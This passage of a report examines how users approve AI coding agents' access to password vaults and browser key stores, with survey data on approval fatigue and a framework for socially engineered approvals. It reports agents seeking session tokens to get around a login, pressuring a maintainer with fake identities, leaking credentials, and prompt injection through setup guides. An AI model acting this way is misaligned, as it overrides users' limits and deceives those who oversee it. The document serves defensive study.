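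Developers often want their commands to use their password vault. 1Password has a command-line tool for this, and users can approve its requests through the desktop app, usually with a fingerprint on a Mac. According to 1Password, the prompt shows the 1Password account and the process that will have access, such as "Terminal". If the user started the agent in that terminal, the prompt may name the terminal and not the agent.

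This approval covers one whole account, even if the agent needs only one database password. Later 1Password commands in the same terminal window can use the account without another prompt, according to 1Password's plugin instructions. On macOS and Linux, the approval also covers shells started inside that window, but on Windows, commands in those shells need separate approval.

The session ends after ten minutes without use or after twelve hours in total, whichever comes first. An agent that used the tool every few minutes from nine in the morning could therefore continue until nine at night on one fingerprint. Locking the app ends the session immediately, though a command already running can finish.

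If the user signs in to 1Password's tool manually, without the desktop app, the session ends after 30 minutes without use, according to 1Password. For these sessions, the tool keeps an encrypted session key on disk. It keeps the decryption key in the shell's environment, where programs started from that shell can normally read it. 1Password recommends using the app instead.

The command-line tool for Bitwarden, another password manager, produces a session key when the user unlocks the vault. Bitwarden describes it as a decryption key for working with the vault's data. The key stays valid until someone locks the vault or logs out, but it doesn't carry over to a new terminal window. A user who forgets to lock the vault could leave a session open for longer than 1Password's twelve-hour limit.

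A command can use any of these sessions to obtain an actual password and show it to the agent. Some agent developers try to prevent this with instructions. Nous Research, which makes Hermes, tells the agent never to print a secret unless the user explicitly asks, and to prefer commands that pass a secret to a program over writing it to a file. These instructions are sensible, but the 1Password session would still release the secret if the model ignored them.

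In *Security concern with allowing terminal complete access to my 1P account*, a thread on 1Password's community forum, a user objects to giving the terminal access to the whole account. 1Password replies that an attacker would already need to read from the terminal, run commands in it or read the computer's memory, and could then do plenty of other damage. But an agent the user started in the terminal could take more from the vault than its task requires without a break-in.

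1Password says its app can log each command, when it ran, which application ran it and which account it used, so users can at least check afterwards. On macOS 27, users must also give each terminal app permission to access data shared by 1Password. This limits which apps can reach the password manager, but the permission stays in effect and also covers any agent running in the terminal.

### A vault key that stays on the device

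On recent Macs, 1Password lets a user unlock a vault by fingerprint without giving the vault's key to whatever program made the request. It stores an encrypted secret on disk and the key to that secret in the Secure Enclave. After the fingerprint matches, 1Password proves its identity with its code signature and passes the encrypted secret to the Secure Enclave, which decrypts and returns it. The app then uses the secret to decrypt the vault. 1Password says that the key in the Secure Enclave never leaves it and that no other app can access it.

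This approval opens a lot of data, but only to one recipient, and the key held in hardware can't be copied along with the files. In *Secure Enclave Details*, an older thread on its forum, 1Password explains that even an attacker with everything on the disk and the Mac's login password couldn't decrypt the vault's master key this way. 1Password also deletes the stored secret when someone adds or removes a fingerprint, or when the user's settings require them to confirm the account password.

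An earlier version, 1Password 6, kept its fingerprint-unlock secret in the Keychain, according to *Clarification on Touch ID + Mac Security*, another thread on the same forum. The secret was obfuscated but not encrypted, so a determined person with the Mac's login password could probably have recovered it. The browsers' keys in the login keychain still lack the Secure Enclave's hardware protection, which hoakley explains is available only to the newer data protection keychain.

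The same feature may be weaker on other systems. When users let 1Password unlock with the computer, it keeps the key in the Secure Enclave on a Mac but in its own protected memory on Windows. Windows users then have to unlock the app manually after each restart. 1Password also lists hardware protection for its device keys on Macs with Apple silicon or a T2 chip, but none on Windows or Linux.

Bitwarden's fingerprint unlock also depends on the system. On Linux, Bitwarden's *Unlock With Biometrics* requires a secret service such as GNOME Keyring, and the user has to enter the master password or a PIN before the fingerprint works. For the Safari extension, the instructions tell users to enter the device's password and click Always Allow if a confirmation window appears. They don't explain what this standing permission covers, so users have to accept it on trust.

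A fingerprint prompt doesn't reveal how well the software protects the key. In *Does bitwarden save master password in TPM*, a thread on Bitwarden's community forum, a participant who had looked only briefly at the Windows code recalls that the fingerprint check on Windows once only controlled access to a stored key. By their account, an update then encrypted that key with another one derived from Windows Hello. If this is right, a program that bypassed the check could have used the stored key before the update, but would have found only an encrypted key afterwards.

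Hardware also can't protect a vault that is already open. The app then holds decrypted data that it can display or fill in, and the user may have approved a command-line session that gives passwords to an agent.

### Rebuilding a vault on another device

1Password users can set up a new device with their account password and Secret Key, so an attacker who has both can open a vault elsewhere without the key in the Secure Enclave. *Vault Raider*, a study by Infantino, Ali and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, showed that a malicious app could obtain both from 1Password on a Mac. The attacker could then rebuild the user's vault on another device. The researchers say this access would last even if the user changed the account password. At the least, the old credentials would still decrypt any vault data the attacker had already copied.

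The researchers could obtain saved passwords from all five desktop password managers they studied (1Password, Keeper, LastPass, KeePassXC and MacPass), though not every product runs on every system. They used test accounts and assumed that the password manager was unlocked and the user had already installed the malicious app. On a Mac, the user also had to have granted the app Accessibility permission, which lets assistive software control other apps. The researchers consider this assumption realistic because about 20 of the 100 popular free Mac apps they examined request the permission.

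The operating system made a considerable difference. macOS lets a password manager check an app's code signature and developer before filling in a password. 1Password used these checks for its main autofill feature but not for every other way of accessing the vault, and most of the other products used them much less. Windows and Linux don't offer comparable checks, but on Linux the password managers' windows stayed visible during the attacks, so a user had some chance of noticing.

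All five developers acknowledged the reports. Keeper and MacPass were working on fixes when the researchers wrote the paper, and Keeper paid a bounty. 1Password told the researchers it was "really restricted by the platform" in which defences it could add. In its documentation, the company accepts the risk that apps with the Accessibility permission may get around the prompt for a command-line session.

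These results show that a permission granted for another purpose can weaken a password manager's own prompt, and that a vault's account credentials deserve at least as much protection as a browser's store key. They don't mean that an ordinary coding agent can open any password manager. Infantino and colleagues tested a purpose-built malicious app, not an agent, and their attacks did not cover the macOS Keychain, which typically requires the user to respond to a system dialog.

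### One approval compared with another

The numbers in this comparison are invented. A user has 200 saved logins in Chrome, each for a different account, and is logged in to 30 of those accounts. An agent needs one of them, the dashboard account, to export last quarter's figures.

If the user approves the request for Chrome's store key, the script can read all 200 passwords and all 30 session cookies. Suppose 50 of the accounts also require a code from a phone, and the user is logged in to 12 of these. Someone with a copy of the data could probably enter the other 150 accounts with the passwords alone and those 12 with the cookies. The task needed only one of these 162 accounts. After the cookies expire, the 150 accounts remain accessible until the user changes their passwords. Clicking Allow instead of Always Allow doesn't change these figures, because a single approval is enough to give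 the script the key.

Now suppose the 200 logins are in a 1Password vault and the user approves a command-line session. The agent can request any of the passwords for up to twelve hours, but it doesn't get the browser's 30 sessions, and the app can log each command. This gives the agent less access, but still much more than the task requires.

A third possibility is to release only the dashboard login. 1Password for Claude, a feature for Anthropic's agent, shows the user the matching vault items before releasing anything. According to 1Password, an approval releases only the items the user selected, and only to that agent session until it ends. The agent can log in to one account, and a request for another login would bring up another prompt. The dashboard may keep the agent logged in after the session ends, because the website sets when its cookie expires.

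Counting accounts is only a rough measure, since a bank login matters more than a newsletter login. An agent given only the login for the user's main email account could reset the passwords of many of the other 199 accounts.

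## How much users understand of what they approve

In the dashboard example, macOS accepted the approval because someone had typed the right password and clicked Allow. But the approval wasn't informed, since the user didn't know what the script would get.

Users can give informed approval only if they know what is requesting access, what the approval releases, why the task needs it and what could happen as a result. The user in the example guesses correctly that the export caused the dialog, and has a rough idea why it needs access, because the script must log in somehow. But they don't know that the "Chrome Safe Storage" key unlocks every saved login, or that a program can keep a copy of the key after the export has finished.

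Users can make an informed decision without much technical knowledge, such as how Chrome encrypts a cookie. They only need to know that the script could read all their saved passwords, and a clearer dialog might tell them so in one sentence.

Approvers can fall short of this in three ways. They may not read the request, they may read it without understanding what it would allow, or they may understand it and approve anyway because refusing would stop the work. The remedy depends on which of these happened, but you can't tell from a log of approvals. Better wording only helps people who read the requests. Fewer requests may help people who have stopped reading them, but won't do much for someone who knows the risk and is close to a deadline.

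### How often people read the requests

The idea of habituation comes from research on older kinds of prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises that research. Studies of Android permissions found that users gave the requests limited attention and had a limited understanding of them. Studies of browser warnings and other security dialogs found that presentation affects how people respond, and that repeated exposure can reduce their attention.

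Permission requests from coding agents are harder to judge than those from phone apps. The Android studies were about access to protected resources on the phone, whereas an agent may ask to run a command it has just written. The developer then has to judge what the command would do and whether it fits the task.

To find out how people handle permission requests, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission, and the other 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of the 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, 31.8% said they check which file the request names, and 20.6% said they approve by default, with some people in more than one group. Of the same 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and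 colleagues think this figure is probably an underestimate.

Self-reports like these are unreliable. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read them carefully. These figures are hard to reconcile unless many people consider a glance at the file name to be close attention. The respondents came from industry contacts, social media and online forums, so they may also have stronger opinions about agents than most developers.

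Interviewees gave some reasons for not reading the requests. One practitioner was quite concerned about permissions at first, but said the requests kept resembling each other and "after that, I stopped caring". This is close to a textbook case of habituation. Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the point of using an agent to save time. That problem was the number of requests, and it would presumably remain even if each one looked different.

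Salerno and colleagues warn agent developers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference. A user who has clicked Allow forty times may be tired or in a hurry, and may not want the agent to make the same choice for them in future.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a paper on permissions for agents' tools, reports that 13 of its 16 study participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss consent prompts, and only 3 read the prompts carefully. A sample this small, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, can't show how common the habit is among developers in general. But someone who does the same in a Keychain dialog grants lasting access without meaning to.

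### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found little connection between how carefully developers review an agent's code and how closely they review its actions. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agents produced. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The sample is too small to tell whether this difference is real.

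Of the seven kinds of action the survey covered, respondents were most guarded about reading secrets or other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review. The share was highest, at 36%, for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Both figures are for respondents in general, not the careful reviewers specifically.

A share of 21% is large when one approval can release a file full of API keys, but the developers in that group aren't necessarily reckless with passwords. Someone who has worked on the same test project for months might reasonably approve a request to read its .env file after only a glance, because they know that the keys in it open nothing of value. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving without close review can be sensible for familiar or low-risk actions, and they treat it as a habit rather than a mistake.

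Developers who inspected diffs during code review, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve requests to read secrets without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Surprisingly, developers who consulted documentation during code review were more likely to approve such requests without close review. The researchers corrected for the number of tests, but they tested 76 pairs of review habits and action types, so the result for any single pair is tentative.

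Developers who gave their agents more independence also showed no sign of checking requests more closely to compensate. If anything, they checked less, so the people who delegate the most may also pay the least attention to approval requests.

The survey's sample doesn't represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media posts, referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, too fast or otherwise suspect. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining respondents who gave a country lived in the United States. Respondents described their own habits over the past month, and nobody observed them approving anything. The researchers also didn't ask which commands respondents had allowed in advance.

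Its most surprising result is that 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

The survey can't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because it took place at a single point in time. People who approve freely may run into more incidents as a result. Heavy users may also hear more stories and approve more requests. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the odds of approving without close review were still about 2.8 times as high among those who knew of incidents. But the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 5.8, partly because only 46 people knew of no incidents. The researchers also didn't measure workload or type of task, either of which could affect both awareness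 and approval. The result is only a reason to doubt that awareness alone makes developers look closely.

### When sensitive data doesn't look sensitive

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of the 107 respondents said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same about email or other personal information. Interviewees specifically ruled out credentials, passwords and tokens.

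But they can follow this rule only if they recognise that a request involves sensitive data. The user in the dashboard example may well be among the 61.7%. They would refuse a script that asked for all their passwords, but the prompt "security wants to access key 'Chrome Safe Storage'" doesn't mention passwords, so they don't apply the rule.

Other rules of thumb from the survey could even make approval more likely:

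- Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. Retrieving a key from the Keychain is read-only, since it changes nothing on the computer.
- Most (81.3%) were more willing when the access had clear bounds. The Keychain dialog names exactly one item, which looks like a narrow request.
- Two-thirds (67.3%) were less likely to approve something that didn't fit the task. The dialog appears in the middle of the export, so it seems to fit.

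Most respondents (76.6%) also checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This makes sense for someone worried about losing files, but it does little to protect a secret, which a program only needs to read.

Approval requests from agents can be just as hard to interpret. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format the paper compares. A developer may understand every word of such a command without knowing what it will do.

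*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run `cargo build`, the ordinary command for building a Rust program. One of the project's dependencies is malicious, and its build script reads the user's SSH key and changes their shell settings. The approval request shows only the build command, so reading it more carefully wouldn't tell the user what the script does.

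Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. They concluded that the way users reviewed requests had contributed to the misuse in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often by switching on what developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. A few reports involved both.

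These numbers don't measure how often an uninformative request leads to harm. Most of the reports came from GitHub, where people file bugs and complaints, and 83 of the 290 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. Most are also about damaged files rather than leaked credentials. In the 207 reports of actual incidents or working attacks, agents leaked secrets in 17% and overwrote or deleted files far more often.

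Credential leaks are harder to notice than harms such as a missing file. Zhong and colleagues found that most users noticed the harm at once. In 8% of the reports that showed whether the user noticed, the user never did, and these cases typically involved credentials that an agent had silently passed on. Users who approve the deletion of the wrong folder soon learn to read such requests more carefully. After approving the release of a key, however, they may see the task succeed and will probably approve the next request of that kind too.

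People may also overestimate how well they understand their agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of the 115 respondents said they fully understood what their agent did, but almost half of the 18 interviewees said they understood it only partly or not at all. The comparison is loose because the respondents ticked a box, while the interviewees talked about their agents for half an hour, which may have exposed gaps in their understanding. One interviewee understood only the output and other things that could be observed directly, which usually don't include a secret that a command reads in the background.

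### Approving a request despite understanding it

Refusing a request causes immediate inconvenience, while any harm from approving it may come later or never. If the user in the dashboard example clicks Deny, the export probably fails and they have to fetch the figures by hand. Even a user who knew what the key gave access to might approve the request because the script seemed harmless and the meeting was in ten minutes.

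Surveys offer some evidence of this reasoning. Half of the respondents to Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. That question was about code, not access to secrets, but the trade-off is similar. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something, so time pressure can also stop people from thinking about the request in the first place.

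Refusing can also seem pointless. After another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking and kept working. The interviewee felt it had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits they had tried to set. The agent may have found a legitimate alternative, but a user with this experience has less reason to refuse next time.

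*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a more direct test. In the study, 113 people in the United States without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, so misunderstanding is less likely to explain what people approved.

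Yan compared three designs. In one, 34 participants approved or denied every action. In another, an AI model reviewed the actions first, and 44 participants decided only those it passed on, which included all seven that went beyond the task. In the third, 35 participants first wrote their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

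The table shows how often participants approved each unnecessary action when a prompt asked them about it.

| Action beyond the task | Approving every action | After a model's review | After writing own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
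| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. The share of unnecessary actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among participants who decided on every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and then they usually approved the action. Participants in this group explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead.

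Participants who had chosen "never" for private information got no prompt about private messages, so the 73.9% in the table's last column leaves out the people most likely to refuse. Yan points out that the study therefore can't explain why this group approved more. Yan also added people to the group after random assignment had ended, though the main result was similar without them.

Not every approval in the table is a mistake. Many people would be glad if an assistant called the airport without being told to. Approvals that go against a participant's own stated wishes are a better sign of trouble. Before the simulation, Yan asked everyone whether the assistant should take particular actions automatically, ask first or never take them. In the group with rules, 56 prompts were about an unnecessary action that the participant had earlier said the assistant should never take, and participants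 approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the circumstances, or a specific, helpful-sounding request may just be harder to refuse than a hypothetical one.

These participants could have refused all seven unnecessary actions and still finished the day's tasks, so fear of stopping the work doesn't explain their approvals. In the dashboard example, a refusal would stop the export, which gives the user another reason to approve. But the simulation didn't put anyone's real money or messages at risk, and people might be stricter with their own. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's confidence in a permission system isn't good evidence that it protects them.

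### What a 93% approval rate shows

Salerno and colleagues mention approval fatigue in Claude Code, whose users approve 93% of manual permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which introduces automatic review as an alternative to manual approval. Anthropic writes that users stop paying close attention over time, but doesn't explain how many prompts or users it counted. The figure also measures only how often users accepted requests, not whether they read them.

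Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave a higher figure, 97%. Anthropic took this to suggest that many users click through reflexively, though it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate is hard to interpret because it doesn't show which requests were dangerous. Suppose 3 of every 100 requests are dangerous and should be refused. A perfectly careful user would approve 97%, but so would a user who approved the three dangerous requests and refused three harmless ones by mistake.

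The approval rate also leaves out actions that never triggered a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have run it in the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues, citing the same study, say that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may be supervising the work as a whole instead of checking each step, and approval rates don't measure that kind of supervision. It does little to protect secrets, because an interruption can't take back a key that a script has already read.

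Anthropic compares the 97% with how users respond when Claude presents a plan for approval. Users reject 39% of plans, so they clearly read some of what Claude Code shows them. But the two decisions aren't equivalent, because a developer may reject a plan if they would rather solve the problem another way, while there is little to disagree with in a request to run the project's tests.

A stronger test is to show people a request they ought to refuse and count how many refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a specially prepared environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

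Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain this decline, but so could tiredness or a wish to finish. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and don't track changes in the same person.

The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to developers at work, because the testers had no code or credentials of their own at stake. Anthropic describes the commands as "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them in its post, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automatic review, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The test doesn't distinguish testers who approved a command without looking at it from those who read it but didn't see the danger.

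Even with those reservations, the experiment is better evidence about attention than the 93% or the 97%, because it measures what people do with a dangerous request. But it covers only agent approval requests. A Keychain dialog appears less often, looks different and requires a password. These differences might make a user stop and think, or the user might type the password as automatically as they do when logging in.

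### The chance that one harmful request gets through

One mistaken approval is enough to expose a store key, so the relevant risk is the chance that a user approves at least one harmful request. This chance rises quickly with the number of requests.

Suppose that half of all requests go unread, and that an agent makes four harmful ones over some period. To keep the calculation simple, assume that:

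- the user approves every request they don't read
- the user recognises and refuses every harmful request they do read
- harmful requests are as likely to go unread as any others
- whether the user reads one request has no effect on whether they read the next

Under these assumptions, the user stops each harmful request with a probability of 0.5 and stops all four with a probability of 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. The probability that at least one gets through is therefore 1 − 0.0625, or about 94%.

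It is optimistic to assume that readers always recognise harm, as the `cargo build` example shows. If they recognised only half of the harmful requests they read, they would have a 25% chance of stopping each harmful request, and the chance that at least one of the four got through would be 99.6%.

Other assumptions probably make the result too high. Harmful requests may stand out, and 63.6% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they check unexpected requests more carefully. Reading habits also differ between people. In the extreme case, where half of all users read every request and the other half read none, half of all requests would still go unread, but only 50% of users would let a harmful one through.

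To keep the chance of mistakenly approving at least one of four harmful requests below 10%, a user who is the only safeguard would have to stop each one with a probability of more than 97%. The calculation doesn't estimate how often coding agents make harmful requests, and many users may encounter them very rarely.

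## When an approval is obtained by social engineering

Social engineering means getting past a protection by manipulating a person instead of attacking the software. For example, a caller might claim to be from the IT department and talk an employee into resetting a password. The same approach can work on the user of a coding agent, because the user can click Allow in a security dialog and the agent normally can't.

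The user in the dashboard example was wrong about what the approval would release. That alone doesn't mean anyone manipulated them, because people also make such mistakes on their own.

### Three conditions

An approval counts as socially engineered if it meets three conditions:

- The approver has authority that the requester lacks.
- The approver is mistaken about what the approval will do.
- The requester's message, or the setting in which it arrives, produced the mistake.

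The requester is whoever is trying to get access, which can be the agent or an outsider whose text the agent is following. It isn't necessarily the requesting process, which in the dashboard example is Apple's "security" tool.

The first condition excludes cases where there is nobody to persuade. Silverfort found that any program under the user's account could read Claude Code's login tokens without a dialog, so obtaining them required no deception.

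For the second condition, the effects of an approval include which secrets it releases, who gets them and for how long. If a user clicks Always Allow knowing that any later script can then use the `security` command to get the key, that may be a poor decision, but nobody has deceived the user.

The third condition is the hardest to apply. In the original example, the agent said nothing about the dialog, and Chrome's developers chose the unclear name in it, so the approval resulted from a poorly worded dialog and the user's error. Suppose instead that the agent had written, just before the dialog appeared, "macOS will ask you to confirm access to the dashboard. Click Allow to continue." The user would make the same mistake, but it would come from the agent's message, so the approval would meet all three conditions.

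One test for social engineering is whether the user would have been as likely to make the mistake if they had seen only the dialog. The answer won't always be clear, because a misleading message and a misleading dialog can reinforce each other. A user who saw only the dialog might look up the name "Chrome Safe Storage", but the agent's explanation removes their reason to, so it seems fair to count the explanation as a cause.

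### How it differs from other tricks and mistakes

Social engineering differs from prompt injection in that it deceives a person rather than a model. NHIMG, which publishes a journal on machine identities, makes the same distinction, describing the target of social engineering as the human decision-maker. Prompt injection can lead to social engineering, but an agent can also follow planted text and read an unprotected .env file without anyone approving it.

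Password phishing gives the attacker the password itself, often through a fake login page. Malware that displays a fake Keychain dialog is also phishing. A genuine Keychain dialog sends the password to macOS, and the requester gets only what macOS releases. The usual advice against phishing is to check that a request is genuine, which doesn't help if the dialog is genuine but the explanation for it is wrong.

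Some attackers who already have a password repeatedly send login requests to the owner's phone until the owner accepts one to make them stop. The owner may understand that a stranger is trying to get in, in which case the attacker has worn them down without deceiving them. A coding agent can have a similar effect without malice if it keeps retrying something the user has refused. But a user may also conclude that a dialog that keeps returning is a harmless bug. If they are wrong, the repetition has caused a mistake, and the approval does count as obtained by social engineering.

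Plain user error needs no contribution from the requester. For example, a user may mean to click Allow and hit Always Allow by accident.

### OWASP's category for misplaced trust in agents

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, worked with more than 100 experts and practitioners to list the ten most critical risks for AI agents (OWASP, 2025). The ninth, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" (ASI09), covers much of this problem. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, summarise it as confident, polished explanations that mislead human operators into approving harmful actions.

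The list has separate entries for hidden prompts that redirect an agent (ASI01) and for the abuse of identities and privileges (ASI03), which includes leaked credentials. A single incident could involve all three. Planted text might redirect an agent, which then persuades its user to release a key that grants far more access than the task needs.

OWASP's summary refers to harmful actions, but under the three conditions, an approval from a badly misled approver counts as social engineering even if the request turns out to do no damage.

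Other descriptions of the category disagree about intent. NHIMG calls it a persuasion-driven attack that exploits an agent's fluency and apparent authority. Snyk, a software security company, says in its training page *Human-agent trust exploitation* that the abuse of trust can be intentional or unintentional, and that the agent itself can be responsible. The three conditions are closer to Snyk's view because none of them mentions intent.

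The category's place on the list doesn't show how often such approvals happen. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the ten risks are not theoretical and name a real example for six of them, but not for ASI09. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* refers to cases of invoice fraud through AI assistants, though PointGuard sells protection against this risk.

### Four test cases

The table applies the definition to four cases. In all of them, the approver has authority that the requester lacks.

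| Case | Is the approver mistaken about the effect? | Did the request or its setting produce the mistake? | Social engineering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's text steers the agent, which then asks for access | Usually | Yes, if the agent passes on a misleading reason | Usually |
| An agent with a harmless task describes a broad request only by its aim | Yes, if the user takes the aim for the whole effect | Yes | Yes, without intent |
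| An agent knowingly misleads the user | Yes, if the user believes it | Yes | Yes |
| A user approves an accurate dialog from habit | Often | Normally no | Normally no |

Suppose an outsider plants an instruction in a project's setup guide. The agent follows it and asks the user for access, describing this as a normal setup step. The agent is only repeating the outsider's false reason, so it isn't lying. The real requester is the outsider, who used prompt injection on the agent and then, through the agent, social engineering on the user.

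A user who reads the guide may not notice the problem either. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test in which 15 people each reviewed three setup guides and flagged anything unusual. None of them identified the malicious instructions. They reported nothing unusual in 53.3% of the reviews, commented on grammar or wording in 40%, and suspected that something might be inappropriate in only 6.6%. The group was small and was reviewing documents, not answering permission prompts, but a user who sees only the agent's request has even less information than these reviewers had.

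The agent might instead describe the effect accurately, writing, "The setup guide requires the key to every password saved in Chrome. I can't see why setup would need it." If the user then approves, the outsider has still steered the agent, but nobody has deceived the user about what the key unlocks.

**A harmless task with a broad request.** In the dashboard example, the agent might write, "I need access so that I can log in to the dashboard." This is true, but it leaves out that the same access covers all the other saved logins, and a user could easily assume it covers only the dashboard.

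People often describe requests by their aim, usually without misleading anyone. "Run the test suite" is a good description of `npm test`, but the same style of description could leave out the most important fact about a script that reads a browser's store key. Someone who lends a plumber their house key knows which rooms it gives access to, but browser users generally don't know what the store key opens, so they can judge the request only by its aim.

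This can be called social engineering even if the agent didn't mean to manipulate anyone, because the user holds the same false belief as the victim of a deliberate trick and got it in the same way. The message could even be word for word the same, so a user who sees only the message can't tell an honest agent from a dishonest one. Some readers may still prefer a milder name, such as "misleading request", since "social engineering" normally implies a manipulator.

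*Incident Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, describes a cyber test with open internet access and some safety filters off. During the test, an agent used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, though AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world.

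The maintainer had the authority to accept code into the project, which the agent lacked. The maintainer refused, so the agent's attempt at social engineering did not obtain an approval. The incident also involved no credential store, but it weakens the assumption that an agent will mislead people only if someone tells it to.

Establishing what a language model knows is difficult. The clearest evidence would probably be a mismatch between an agent's working notes and its message to the user, for example if the agent mentions every saved password in its notes but only the dashboard in its message.

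Suppose the dialog reads, "This gives the export script the key to all passwords saved in Chrome," and the user clicks Allow out of habit, without reading it. The user may well be mistaken about the effect, but the requester told the truth, so the third condition is not met.

The definition is weakest here, because the requester may have helped to create the habit. If forty earlier requests looked the same and were all harmless test runs, a user might take the next one for another test run. That belief comes from the setting, whether or not anyone planned it. A user who is tired of prompts and no longer forms any belief about them is a different case. In practice, the two users would be hard to tell apart.

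### Why intent matters for blame but not for exposure

If the user allows the request, macOS releases the same key in all four cases, so the key is exposed whether the request came from a thief or from an agent trying to be helpful.

Who deserves the blame depends on how the approval was obtained. An outsider who plants instructions is responsible for the deception. If an honest agent describes its requests only by their purpose, much of the responsibility lies with the people who designed those requests. A user who ignored a clear warning can hardly blame the agent for hiding something.

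After an approval like this, it makes sense to treat the passwords as exposed, even if the agent was only trying to help. A helpful agent is probably less dangerous than a thief, because it is likely to use only the one login it needs, while a thief will try to use all the passwords. But the user can't easily check what happened to the key afterwards, and a helpful agent can still expose passwords by accident. In one of Okta's tests, an agent entered its whole credential store in a web form although nobody was trying to obtain it.

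Intent also affects which remedies work. Better instructions may get an honest agent to describe its requests fully, but they are much less reliable with an agent that is trying to mislead.

### Casa's agent went for session tokens

At Casa, Codex tried to get an employee's session tokens so that it could export data from a dashboard. The incident is close to the invented example, but it isn't a case of social engineering. Casa points out that the agent could have stopped and explained that it had no access.

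Casa lists the agent's steps as a plan and doesn't say how many the agent completed before the employee shut it down. Casa thinks the alert from its monitoring software was justified.

Casa calls the agent's approach textbook session cookie theft, the technique that attackers use after installing malware. It says the only difference is that the agent was trying to help, and that the result on the machine is identical. According to Casa, agents are built to complete the task and may try another approach when one fails. By default, they don't distinguish between trying a different route into a service and taking browser cookies to get around a login.

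Casa doesn't mention the employee approving any dialog, or say what Codex told them or whether they had allowed any of its commands. On the facts Casa gives, the employee wasn't mistaken for long, if at all, and didn't release anything in response to a misleading request. The incident therefore shows an agent seeking credentials that nobody had offered it. The evidence is a single account by the company concerned, which sells security products, though a company has little to gain from inventing an incident on its own machines.

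Casa seems to see the connection with social engineering. It tells readers not to give an agent more access just because it asks, and to be sceptical if an agent requests broader permissions to "work around" something. It also warns people who operate language models to beware of being manipulated themselves, but leaves that subject for another post.

In the full chain, an agent's misleading request would lead a user to approve a security dialog, which would release a browser's store key. Casa's incident involved the agent and the session tokens but no approved dialog. In Okta's Keychain test, the user had clicked "always allow" earlier, and the secret was a Wi-Fi password. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved dangerous commands, but the commands never ran. None of these is a first-hand report of the whole chain. Each part is plausible, and some have happened separately, but the dashboard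 example is invented.

### "The user approved, so the access was authorised"

After a credential leaks, it is tempting to end the discussion by pointing out that the user clicked Allow. As a full argument, this has four premises:

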